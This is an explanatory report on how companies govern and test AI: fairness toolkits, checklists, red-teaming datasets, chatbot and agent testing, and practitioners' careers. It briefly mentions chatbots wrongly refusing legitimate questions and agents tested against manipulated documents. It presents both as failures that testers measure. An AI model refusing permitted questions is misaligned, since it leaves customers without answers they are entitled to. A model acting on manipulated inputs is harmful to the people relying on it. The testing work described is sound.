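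Lack of training also makes it harder for colleagues to work together. Data scientists have trouble explaining a fairness audit or a SHAP chart to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to translate policy into instructions engineers can follow. A lawyer who receives the figure 0.6 without an explanation may assume the model is faulty, or that the data scientist has already dealt with any problem.

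It was also unclear whether explanation tools merely fail to help people find problems or make them worse at it. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment on 119 practitioners, with the design and hypotheses registered in advance. Some participants worked without explanation tools, while others got charts from SHAP or a GAM, or an interactive toolkit for exploring the model.

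Participants with charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without explanation tools, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The researchers think that people stop looking once they have an explanation that seems good enough. Interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, took more mental effort but did not prevent the problem. Neither did prior experience with machine learning. Participants who were less confident and more sceptical tended to answer more accurately.

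This is stronger evidence than interviews can provide, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools. However, the participants were working on an unfamiliar exercise, whereas a bank's validator may have weeks with a model and years of experience with the bank's data. A validator could still guard against the problem by writing down which information ought to matter before opening the charts, which would make any surprise harder to explain away.

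### The work of adapting a checklist

Checklists are meant to make a team stop and think in a similar way. A team at Microsoft Research developed a well-known one with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The checklist covers six phases, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. Teams using it identify everyone the system may affect, including people who never use it, and consider the benefits and harms for each group. They also test the system with a range of people even if it meets its fairness criteria, because the criteria may have missed something. If the system later fails those criteria and the team cannot fix it, the team considers shutting it down.

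*AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes its items as a starting point for teams to customise. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines what that customising involves. In interviews of about an hour, 13 practitioners from seven organisations (technology companies and public agencies) thought aloud as they adapted the checklist to their own projects, and sketched how their teams would use it. Only three had used the checklist before, so most were predicting how the work would go.

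Turning questions into tasks was hard. One participant, who worked on policy and risk, loved an item about who gains or loses power through the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone has to answer that for each project. At the invented insurer, that item might become the task "Check that a customer can appeal to a handler who has not seen the assistant's recommendation", assigned to the claims manager with a deadline.

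Participants mostly expected project or product managers to adapt the checklist, with help from data scientists. But it was often unclear who was responsible for this work, or who could say that an item was complete. One participant preferred to add fairness to existing privacy reviews, because colleagues were tired of reviews. That saves time, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness may be overlooked among the privacy questions.

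Adapting the checklist can also prevent arguments later. A data science manager who worked on healthcare projects described holding a meeting about it at the start. When someone later asked why the model included race or gender, the team could refer back to that discussion and explain that they needed this information to measure how the model affected different groups. Seven of the nine practitioners in the 2022 toolkit study had missed this point.

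Teams that reuse an old form risk copying its gaps. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that used a template to document one dataset, then modified that document for a second dataset that seemed similar. The first document lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out again.

Documentation has nevertheless become more useful in some companies. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which practitioners built internal databases of failures that users had reported. Standards still vary between teams, it is often unclear who is responsible for a document, and models change faster than people update their descriptions. For the loan model, a useful record would include the ratio of 0.6, the options the bank considered, who accepted the result and why, and when to review it. A form with a box for "fairness test completed" would include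 none of this and could easily become a formality.

### Why these tools help little with free text

Fairlearn can compare loan decisions across groups because each applicant's group is known and each loan is either approved or denied. Measuring equal opportunity also requires knowing which decision was right. Letters drafted by the insurer's claims assistant and the bank's call summaries have no single right version to compare them with.

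To use a fairness metric, someone first has to turn the letters into data. Suppose readers check whether each letter explains how to appeal, and find that 90% of letters to fluent English speakers do, compared with 63% of letters to customers with limited English. The ratio is 0.7, and the insurer has found a problem worth investigating. Most of the work went into choosing what to look for and reading the letters rather than calculating the ratio. This metric would not show whether the letters to one group were also less respectful.

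Practitioners told researchers that they struggle to define fair output when a model can produce almost anything and may affect people they had not considered. A chatbot, for example, can repeat a stereotype about people who are not customers and never see the conversation, so it may not be clear which groups to compare. Practitioners also struggle to assess inappropriate tone and emotional manipulation with existing toolkits, and want ways to evaluate a whole conversation.

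SHAP and LIME have a related limitation. They can help explain why a model labelled an email as a complaint, since the output is a single label. A drafted letter has hundreds of words, each generated partly from those before it. Showing which words in the claim file made "unfortunately" more likely would not explain why the letter left out the appeal process. Checklists are easier to adapt to generated text because questions about purpose and affected people don't depend on the form of the output, but companies need other tests for the text itself.

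### What commercial governance software adds

A company with hundreds of AI systems can lose track of its forms and test results, so vendors sell AI governance software to organise them. A typical product combines an inventory, risk questionnaires, approval steps and storage for model cards and test results. It may also match these documents to the requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act. Some products connect to models in use, compute metrics and alert someone when one crosses a limit.

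Such software can help with the ownership problem that Madaio and colleagues found, for example by reminding the person responsible for a checklist item, or by blocking a launch until the right person approves it. Somebody still has to choose the limits. The bank's loan model would trigger an alert if the software's default were the four-fifths rule, but would pass if it were equal opportunity. A bank that keeps the default lets its vendor make a decision that the bank's own lawyers and lenders should have discussed.

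People may use the software without it changing outcomes. A vendor may be able to show that customers complete more assessments or approve systems faster, but both could happen because people fill in the forms carelessly. A company could get better evidence by introducing the software in some units before others, then comparing how many people each unit wrongly refused or how quickly it corrected faults.

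Independent evidence of that quality is rare for RAI tools of any kind, since researchers have run few controlled experiments. The computational tools Deng and colleagues name are mainly free ones such as Fairlearn, so their findings don't directly show what commercial platforms achieve. They call for more research on how tools work alongside training, incentives and decision rights in real organisations.

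The 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that a tool helps just because it is designed to, although explanation charts do a different job from governance software. Before buying, a company could run a small test by giving reviewers old cases with known faults, letting half the reviewers use the software, and counting how many faults each group finds.

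## How companies test chatbots and agents built on outside models

A company has to ask a chatbot questions and judge the replies to find out whether it gives customers the right answers, because fairness toolkits and explanation charts can't show that. Suppose the invented insurer wants a chatbot on its website that tells customers what their policies cover. The chatbot runs on a large language model from an outside developer. The developer has already tested the model for dangerous and offensive output, but it has never seen the insurer's chatbot, so the insurer still has to test the chatbot itself.

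### What a company adds to the model

A chatbot is an application, meaning a model together with everything a company builds around it. An insurer, for example, might write a system prompt and connect the model to its policy booklets, so that it can look up the relevant passage before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). It might also add guardrails and give the model a tool for checking a customer's account. Any of these parts can fail even when the model works well. If the search returns last year's booklet, the model may summarise it accurately and still tell a customer that the policy covers a kind of flood it now excludes.

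The additions can also make the model itself less safe. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which this happened after developers connected a model to documents, changed its system prompt slightly or trained it further on harmless data. Goh and colleagues, who work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, treat an application as a black box. They leave its instructions, documents and guardrails in place, send it messages like those a user might write, and judge only its replies.

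Seventeen organisations that had deployed generative AI tried this kind of testing in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched them with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025. The deployers came from ten industries and included banks, a hospital and an airport, but also software firms, so the evidence does not come only from ordinary companies. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them only in a trial version or for a limited group of users. Staff used 12 of the applications, and customers or the public used the other five.

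The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how these companies tested their applications but not how well the applications performed.

### Choosing risks and writing test cases

Testing begins with deciding which failures matter. In an example from Goh and colleagues, an aircraft parts manufacturer may worry little about hateful content but a great deal about wrong technical answers. The priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot.

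In the pilot, 15 of the 17 deployers prioritized the risk of inaccurate or incomplete answers. Nine were concerned about breaking rules specific to their use, such as those on investment advice, and nine about harmful or offensive content. Only five prioritized unfair bias, the subject of most of the toolkits in the previous section. The deployers did not have time to test everything on their lists.

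Some companies, such as the bank Standard Chartered, started from a long published list of risks and rated each one. Changi Airport started from what mattered to travellers and its own staff. The AI Verify Foundation considers the airport's approach faster, but warns that a company may later have to justify what it left out.

The company then needs something to measure for each risk.

| Application in the pilot | Risk | What the testers measured |
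|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | How often a draft invented or contradicted facts, and how similar the drafts from one input were |
| Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
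| Tookitaki's assistant for anti-money-laundering staff | Wrong facts in its written accounts | Whether amounts, dates, names and key instructions were present and correct |

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding good test cases, the most common problem reported. Changi General Hospital had years of patient records to test a tool that summarises medical reports, but someone still had to mark up the correct facts in them. At the airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with business staff to invent typical users, then had a language model write many questions those users might ask.

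The insurer could take most of its test cases from calls to its customer service line. One might be "Does my home insurance cover my daughter's laptop at university?" A claims specialist would write down the facts a correct answer must contain, including the limit on items away from home. The insurer would also add rare situations, such as a customer who moves house on the day of a burglary, and attempts to misuse the chatbot.

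A company should also write test cases the way its customers write. At the Thai bank Kasikornbank, testers questioned a chatbot that only explained staff insurance benefits in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. If they had tested only in standard English, they would have learned little about how the chatbot handles the other three.

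### What red-teaming datasets leave out

Companies can also download general collections of red-teaming prompts, but testers in the pilot rarely used them, and then mainly to check for harmful or offensive content. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) give several reasons not to rely on them more. They interviewed 22 people who create red-teaming datasets or reuse them in research, and concluded that these people tend to overlook the context of use, the kind of interaction and the particular user when they think about risk.

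Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single messages and the model's reply to each. A dataset of single messages can't show whether a chatbot contradicts itself during a conversation. For example, a customer may send an insurer's chatbot 15 messages after a kitchen fire, and the chatbot's twelfth reply might contradict its third.

Ten of the interviewees reused existing datasets and usually inherited their definitions of harm. Those who made their own had to decide what to include. One team that tested for stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another interviewee asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use damages eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one told the user not to worry. Whether either answer is harmful depends partly on who reads it, which a general list of harms doesn't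 account for.

None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Several thought such experts would help, for example by judging whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work.

Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so their habits don't show what banks or retailers do. Those habits still matter to ordinary companies, because a company that downloads a dataset also adopts the choices its makers made. The insurer's RAI lead should at least read 50 of the prompts and ask whether any of the insurer's customers would write something similar.

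### Scoring the answers

Someone then has to decide whether each reply is good enough. In the pilot, people and language models were the two most common judges, and most pairs used both. A claims specialist who needs three minutes per conversation would spend 15 hours on 300 of them and have to start again after every change. A language model can score all 300 in minutes, following written instructions such as "Fail any reply that promises cover the policy does not give".

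Instructions for scoring replies have to be very precise. The AI Verify Foundation points out that testers use "faithfulness" for two different measures: whether the source supports the reply, and whether the source doesn't contradict it. If a chatbot says an insurance policy covers garden sheds but the policy booklet never mentions sheds, the reply fails the first measure and passes the second.

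A model that scores summaries may also give every fact the same weight. At the hospital, the number of polyps could matter more than everything else in a colonoscopy report, because doctors use such findings to decide when to examine the patient again. A summary that gets nine other facts right but the number of polyps wrong might score 90% and still be useless.

The hospital's testing firm, SoftServe, partly avoided this problem by looking inside the application. It compared the facts the model had extracted with a list that a medical expert had checked. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether they led to the application's recommendation. Ordinary code can do both comparisons without a second language model. This takes more work, but when a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can see whether the application misread the report or misapplied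 the guidelines.

Where a company does use a model as a judge, people need to check its scores, as with the bank's call summaries. The insurer could have two claims specialists score 60 conversations without seeing the model's scores, then look at every disagreement. Sometimes the model will be wrong, but the specialists will also disagree with each other in some cases, which means the insurer hasn't yet decided what a good answer is. The consultancy PwC, which took part in the pilot, also warns that a judge from the same family of models as the application may be biased, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

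Such checks depend on people who have other jobs. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) lists getting busy experts to test each small improvement as one of the challenges at the hospital. One remedy is to have the system report its confidence in each extracted fact and send only the doubtful cases to a person. The hospital would still have to sample the confident cases, as the bank's validator did with the summaries that passed.

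### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the insurer's chatbot gets through 300 test conversations without a single failure. This does not show that it never fails. If it fails in a share *p* of all conversations, and the test conversations are a random sample of them, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

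(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The chatbot could therefore be failing in about 1% of conversations, which would be about 500 failures a year if customers have 50,000 conversations with it. The true number may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 500.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same figure. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Tests reveal less about small groups of customers. If only 30 of the 300 conversations imitate customers with limited English, the chatbot could still be failing almost 10% of the time with those customers.

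Most testers in the pilot used only a few hundred cases, partly because choosing the risks and measures took so much time. Testing firms can also miscalculate how many cases are needed. In a guest article in the foundation's report on the pilot, a co-founder of Guardrails AI says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses. It actually takes about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of catching one.

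The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 625 failures a year. Another assumption is that the conversations are really different from one another. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had used a dataset that listed more than 100 harmful actions, but most turned out to be the same actions in different words. Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, which they made from the basic ones, an average of 21 from each. The harder prompts show how the chatbots handle variations, but they aren't 33,600 independent tests.

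The insurer still has to choose a pass mark. Goh and colleagues found no general standard for "safe enough", and suggest using the first results as a baseline and reading the failures to decide which ones the organisation can tolerate. They also score safety separately from usefulness. A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect safety score, so it makes sense for the airport to count wrongly refused questions too.

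It would be a mistake for the insurer to set a single pass mark for all errors, because it could tolerate 500 clumsy replies a year but not 500 customers who wrongly believe they have flood cover. Testing 300 conversations can't rule out the second outcome, so the insurer might have the chatbot quote the exact clause and pass questions about floods to a person.

### Guardrails, repairs and repeat tests

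When a test finds a failure, the company can change the instructions, the documents or the guardrails. An insurer, for example, might add a guardrail that holds back any reply that contains "you are covered" but no reference to a policy clause.

General-purpose filters catch obviously violent or hateful text, but they don't account for a particular company's requirements. Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot that should not discuss self-harm, because the company doesn't want to be liable for advice on it. A general filter would still allow a kind and careful reply on the subject. But refusing to respond at all could leave someone in danger without help, so the company would do better to have its chatbot give a helpline number and alert a member of staff.

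Practitioners at an AI assurance event concluded that companies can't copy guardrails from one application to another, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections Insights and Readiness for 2026*. A filter that rightly stops a bank's chatbot from discussing injuries would block an insurer's customer from asking whether their motor policy covers a broken leg.

Repairs can also cause new faults. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes a test in the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which succeeded the pilot in July 2025. A medical school at Nanyang Technological University uses a voicebot that plays a patient so that students can practise talking to patients. The testing firm Knovel Engineering asked the voicebot the same 29 questions in three sessions, in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice. After the school fixed the first faults,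 the voicebot resisted manipulation better, but the updates made it less stable when switching between English and Chinese.

Knovel also found that the patient behaved the same way regardless of the speaker's tone. The school uses the voicebot to teach empathy, so the patient should react noticeably when students are rude. This flaw is not a safety fault in the usual sense, and a standard list of AI risks would probably not have led anyone to look for it.

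By May 2026, the pilot and sandbox together had covered 30 applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists the 13 newest, which include a retailer's customer service chatbot and a property developer's internal chatbot for managers. The deployers and testers write the published case studies themselves and may keep the test results confidential. Testing firms also use the sandbox to find customers, so the case studies are better evidence of methods and difficulties than of the applications' reliability.

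The insurer should keep its 300 test conversations and run them again after every repair and every update from the model developer. It also needs to monitor real conversations, since customers will ask things that nobody thought to test. If a specialist reads 100 randomly chosen conversations each week and the chatbot fails in 1% of them on average, the specialist will see at least one failure in nearly two weeks out of three and can add it to the test set.

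### Agents and the limits companies put on them

An agent often needs many steps to finish a task, so small error rates add up. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete a five-step task without an error 90% of the time, and a ten-step task only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

Companies have responded by giving agents little autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and studied 20 cases through interviews between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in use or being piloted, though many of them skipped questions.

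- Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes. For 47% it was fewer than five.
- In 14 of the 20 interview cases (70%), the team gave instructions to an existing model without training it further.
- Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% have people check the agent's output, and 52% use a language model as judge.

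The 74% in the last result is the share of respondents who use human evaluation at all, since they could choose several methods and 39% combined a model with human checks. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share who depend primarily on human evaluation.

One interviewed team has an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The team can't quickly tell whether the agent did this well, because mistakes show up later, as a financial loss or a delay for the patient. A programmer can run an agent's code and see within minutes whether it works, but few other users of agents can check its work that quickly. In 15 of the 20 cases, teams had no fixed set of tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, live monitoring or comparing two versions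 in use.

Some teams found that updating the underlying model broke an agent they had built around the old version, so they kept the old version running alongside the new one.

The survey covers finance, healthcare and retail as well as technology, but Pan and colleagues found respondents through events for people who build agents and through their own networks. The figures are also getting old. The teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so companies may now let agents take more steps. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

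The sandbox has since begun to test agents, including some that remember earlier work. Earlybird, an AI accounting start-up, uses agents that read invoices, classify payments and match them to bank records. When they recognise a type of payment, they reuse their earlier decision. One wrong classification could therefore recur every month, and testing documents separately wouldn't reveal the problem. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, Knovel used about 100 documents to test both single tasks and what the agents carried over from one task to the next. In the tests of isolated documents, manipulated documents did not affect later work. The case study still recommends expert review and further checks on what the agents store, and it gives no error rates.

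To find such faults after release, a company needs a record of every step. In *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), Vu, Körner and colleagues, most of whom work for the business software company SAP, propose recording each request, model call, tool use and handover between agents in a standard format. Managers can then use existing software to compare what the agents did with what company policy allows. Vu and colleagues tried this with 18 practitioners and a simulated coffee shop, where agents took orders, managed stock and decided on refunds. In such a shop, the records could reveal a refund that broke the rules even if the customer's final message looked normal. The practitioners also considered it important to see the agents' reasoning, though whether written reasoning reveals why a model acted is a question for alignment research.

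People may also check less carefully once a system is usually right, as the insurer's claims handlers might with the recommendations they review. *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*, the AI Verify Foundation's summary of a meeting in Singapore, reports that practitioners there named this as an emerging risk. A person who has approved 500 of an agent's actions without finding a mistake may not look closely at the next one. The company can test this by inserting a few actions with known errors and counting how many the person stops.

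### Who does the testing

Engineers and outside specialists run most of the tests described here. The pilot required a testing firm independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application. Knovel spent 25 days on Earlybird's agents, while Earlybird spent three. The machine learning and software engineers interviewed by Pan and colleagues brought in subject experts to check answers. In the same researchers' survey, 38% of respondents named technical performance as their top priority in developing agents, and 3% named governance.

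RAI staff usually seem to help decide what to test and what to do about the results. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), on the airport's chatbot, says that AI governance, IT and business teams and the outside testers must work closely together. Goh and colleagues recommend consulting legal, product, technical and compliance staff about the list of risks before anyone writes a prompt. At the e-commerce platform mentioned in the first section, a compliance lead handles safety tests before release. None of the sources measured how RAI staff and engineers divide the work, and the airport is the only ordinary company among the three.

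Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, quoted in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, calls running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". In Saerbeck's experience, the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results. An RAI lead who can't program can help with both. At the insurer, the lead might ask where the 300 conversations came from, how often the judge agreed with the claims specialists, and which policy booklet the specialists used to write the correct answers. If they used last year's booklet, the chatbot may have passed by giving customers out-of-date advice.

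## Backgrounds, pay, promotion and personal risk

Companies often give AI governance to people who already work in privacy, law or compliance, so it is not unusual for a responsible AI lead to be unable to program. Much of the survey evidence about people in these roles comes from the IAPP, formerly the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The IAPP is a not-for-profit membership body that sells training and certification in AI governance, so it benefits when employers and job seekers believe the field is growing.

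### Where practitioners come from

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written with the governance software company Credo AI, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Of respondents, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, and the share was close to 90% among organisations already using AI. The survey dates from spring 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

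The IAPP also asked which department had primary responsibility. Privacy tied for first with legal and compliance at 22% each, followed by IT (17%), data governance (10%), ethics and compliance (6%) and security (5%). Privacy staff are probably overrepresented among IAPP survey respondents, so the true share for privacy may be lower. The figures probably also mix technology firms with ordinary companies.

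Nearly all respondents (98%) expected their organisation to need more people for AI governance within a year, but the IAPP found that only 8% of organisations were recruiting. Companies may be planning to give most of the work to existing staff. At the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, for example, executives choose data stewards in each part of the business to receive special training and help colleagues fill in AI impact assessments. Any employee can also join a "Purple Team" that tries to break AI systems before release and suggests fixes.

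Job advertisements also suggest that companies are adding AI to existing jobs. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, analysed 1,143 US privacy jobs advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. AI was mentioned in 51% of the advertisements, but only 68 job titles included it. Some of those extended an older title, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". When the researchers used software to group the advertisements by wording, AI appeared in several groups, including risk monitoring, legal work and data governance, rather than forming its own.

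Employers wanted people who could work with other departments. The advertisements mentioned communication 1,030 times and the programming language Python 96 times. Four to six years of experience was the most common request, appearing in 35% of the advertisements. The sample includes many ordinary employers, since about 18% of the advertisements were for privacy compliance in healthcare.

Yener and colleagues searched for privacy jobs, so they would have missed most AI governance jobs that companies advertised separately, an important limit they acknowledge. They also had no comparison group, and by 2025 advertisements for many other office jobs may have mentioned AI just as often.

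Privacy staff may find the change easier than it sounds, because many have already changed careers once. ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report, and 55% said that at least half of their team had started out in a completely different field.

### What the work pays

The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Median pay was $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance and $169,700 for those who did both. The technology sector had the highest medians, at $221,000 for technical AI governance jobs and $205,000 for legal and compliance jobs. An RAI lead at an insurer or retailer may therefore earn less than the overall figures suggest.

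People who work on both privacy and AI may earn more because their employers pay for the extra duty, or because companies give that duty to senior people who already earned more. The British recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) reports that privacy professionals often got a pay rise when AI became part of their job, which offers some support for the first explanation. Its salary guide for central London gives separate ranges for the two fields.

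| Level | Data privacy | AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | £50,000–65,000 | £60,000–70,000 |
| Senior analyst | £65,000–80,000 | £70,000–100,000 |
| Manager | £80,000–120,000 | £100,000–130,000 |
| Lead (for AI, lead or head) | £90,000–130,000 | £130,000–150,000 |
| Lawyer | £100,000–150,000 | £100,000–150,000 |
| Director or chief officer | £150,000–250,000 | £150,000–250,000 |

AI governance pays more than privacy at the lower and middle levels, but lawyers and directors earn the same in both fields. In the guide's UK-wide figures, though, the range for AI lawyers starts at £75,000, compared with £85,000 for privacy lawyers.

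Barclay Simpson makes its money by filling these jobs, and its evidence on AI governance may be limited. It reports that AI governance professionals received slightly higher bonuses than privacy professionals, but the percentages it gives for the AI group (14%, 43%, 14% and 29%) are all rounded multiples of one-seventh, so as few as seven people may have answered that question.

### The AIGP certificate

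The best-known qualification is the IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, launched in April 2024 according to Open Exam Prep's *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential* (2026). The multiple-choice exam covers the basics of AI and its risks, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. A candidate who passes should be able to explain what the EU AI Act requires of a deployer, but the exam can't show whether they would notice that a vendor's "94% accuracy" was measured on the wrong kind of claims, or could persuade a claims manager to postpone a launch.

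The IAPP reports that people with the AIGP earn 26% more than people with no certificate. This doesn't mean that passing the exam raises anyone's pay by 26%, since the two groups may differ in other ways, including where they live. Median base salaries were $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. Suppose that everyone earned exactly the median for their region and the certificate made no difference. If 75% of the certificate holders and 30% of the others worked in North America, and the rest in Europe, the average salaries would be:

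certificate holders: 0.75 × $190,000 + 0.25 × $112,000 = $170,500

others: 0.30 × $190,000 + 0.70 × $112,000 = $135,400

The holders would still earn 26% more. These shares are invented to show how easily such a gap can arise. The comparison group is also unusual, because 77% of respondents held at least one IAPP certificate. The IAPP says its results don't necessarily prove cause and effect, but considers it reasonable to conclude that people with more qualifications tend to be more valuable to their employers.

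Employers have been slower to ask for the certificate. The advertisements that Yener and colleagues collected mention the AIGP 16 times, compared with 373 times for the IAPP's main privacy certificate. The AIGP was only about a year old then, and jobs devoted to AI governance would probably mention it more. In the profession report, Heather Domin, who holds the certificate and runs the responsible AI office at the technology company HCLTech, says that it stands out in recruiting.

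### What performance reviews reward

A certificate may help someone get the job, but promotion depends on what the employer measures. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives in technology, financial services, healthcare and the public sector. Most AI practitioners were still judged on speed, accuracy and delivery, and one of them said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model."

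Prevented harm is difficult to show in a performance review. At the invented insurer, the RAI lead kept water damage claims away from the assistant because it had recommended the wrong decision on 15 of 60 test claims. If the insurer receives 2,000 water damage claims a year, this restriction prevents about 500 wrong recommendations. Handlers would have corrected some of these, so the restriction prevents 100 wrong decisions if they would have caught 80%, and 400 if they would have caught 20%. Nobody will know the actual number, because the assistant never processes these claims. The claims manager, however, can report exactly how many minutes the assistant saves on the other claims.

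In the IAPP profession survey, a lack of tangible metrics was the most commonly named challenge in reporting on AI governance, cited by 61% of respondents. Counting completed reviews would give the insurer's RAI lead a reason to rush them, and counting the faults found would give the lead a reason to report trivial ones. A better measure might be the share of planted faults that a review catches, although someone would have to spend time planting them.

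A few ordinary companies have changed what they reward. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a Nordic energy company that added "impact awareness" to the performance reviews of its AI and data teams. Data scientists there get credit for taking part in fairness audits, making systems more transparent or reporting an ethical problem to management. A European telecommunications company gives an internal award to teams that make difficult decisions, such as shelving a promising model because it may be unfair. Without the award, a team that shelves its model would have nothing to show for months of work.

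Deng and colleagues found a similar change in two studies from 2024 and 2025. Good documentation for the continuous evaluation of models counted towards some practitioners' performance targets, whereas in earlier studies people had mostly documented their work on their own initiative and with little reward. None of this shows how common such targets are, or whether people who meet them get promoted.

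Even well-paid specialists may not rise far. Yener and colleagues cite a study of corporate security staff at four Australian organisations, which found that their careers hit a ceiling because companies saw them as specialists with limited influence over executives. RAI staff could face the same ceiling. In the IAPP survey, the most senior person working on AI governance in more mature programmes was typically a vice president or senior manager, while top executives tended to lead the newer ones. Progression seems to matter to these people, since 29% of the privacy and AI governance professionals in Barclay Simpson's survey put career development first when considering a new job, almost as many as the 30% who put pay first.

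### Who takes the risk of speaking up

Practitioners who delay a launch may lose more than a bonus. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. It identifies three main obstacles: companies put product launches first, judged work by metrics that ethics work rarely improved, and reorganised teams so often that practitioners lost the relationships they relied on. One intern, who had three bosses in three months, was asked to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, but never saw strong enough evidence to do so.

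As a result, raising a problem depended on individuals willing to make themselves unpopular. One interviewee said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky because the process didn't provide for it. Another, who had started an employer's AI ethics work, left after realising that anyone who found a serious fault close to launch might have to blow the whistle without any protection. This interviewee said that people in such jobs are often too junior to make these decisions.

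Many interviewees said that people from marginalised groups bear the most risk. Their own experience of discrimination may make them feel they have to speak up, and exhaustion or retaliation may then drive them out of the company. One woman of colour described having to answer hostile comments with patience and diplomacy. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020, as a warning.

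These are people's accounts of their own workplaces, and Ali and colleagues did not compare the careers of people who spoke up with those of people who stayed quiet. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused to be interviewed because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have had more complaints than most, but the people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk. Four interviewees refused to be recorded.

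The later evidence from ordinary companies is much thinner. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that AI teams often had neither the time nor the political leverage to slow or stop a project over ethical concerns. It also describes a financial services company that names an ethics lead for each project, so that everyone knows who should raise problems. This probably helps get problems reported, but colleagues also know whom to blame for a delay, so the project's manager shouldn't write the ethics lead's performance review.

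A bank's model validator probably takes less personal risk by raising objections than the people Ali and colleagues interviewed. Coworkers expect validators to find faults, and a validator who never found any would look careless. An RAI lead in a retail group has no such tradition to rely on, so the same objection may look like a personal crusade.

### Smaller teams with more to do

Many organisations are giving AI work to privacy teams that already have too little time. Yener and colleagues cite an IAPP finding that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance. In the ISACA survey, the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. If a team shrinks that much and its existing work stays the same, each person has 60% more to do, not counting AI reviews.

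The drop in the median may exaggerate what happened within companies, since smaller organisations may have made up more of the sample in 2026. But other answers also suggest a shortage. Of the respondents, 47% said they had too few technical privacy staff, 43% said their budget was too small, and half expected it to shrink in the next 12 months. Automation probably explains little of the drop, because ISACA found that only 13% used AI in their privacy work.

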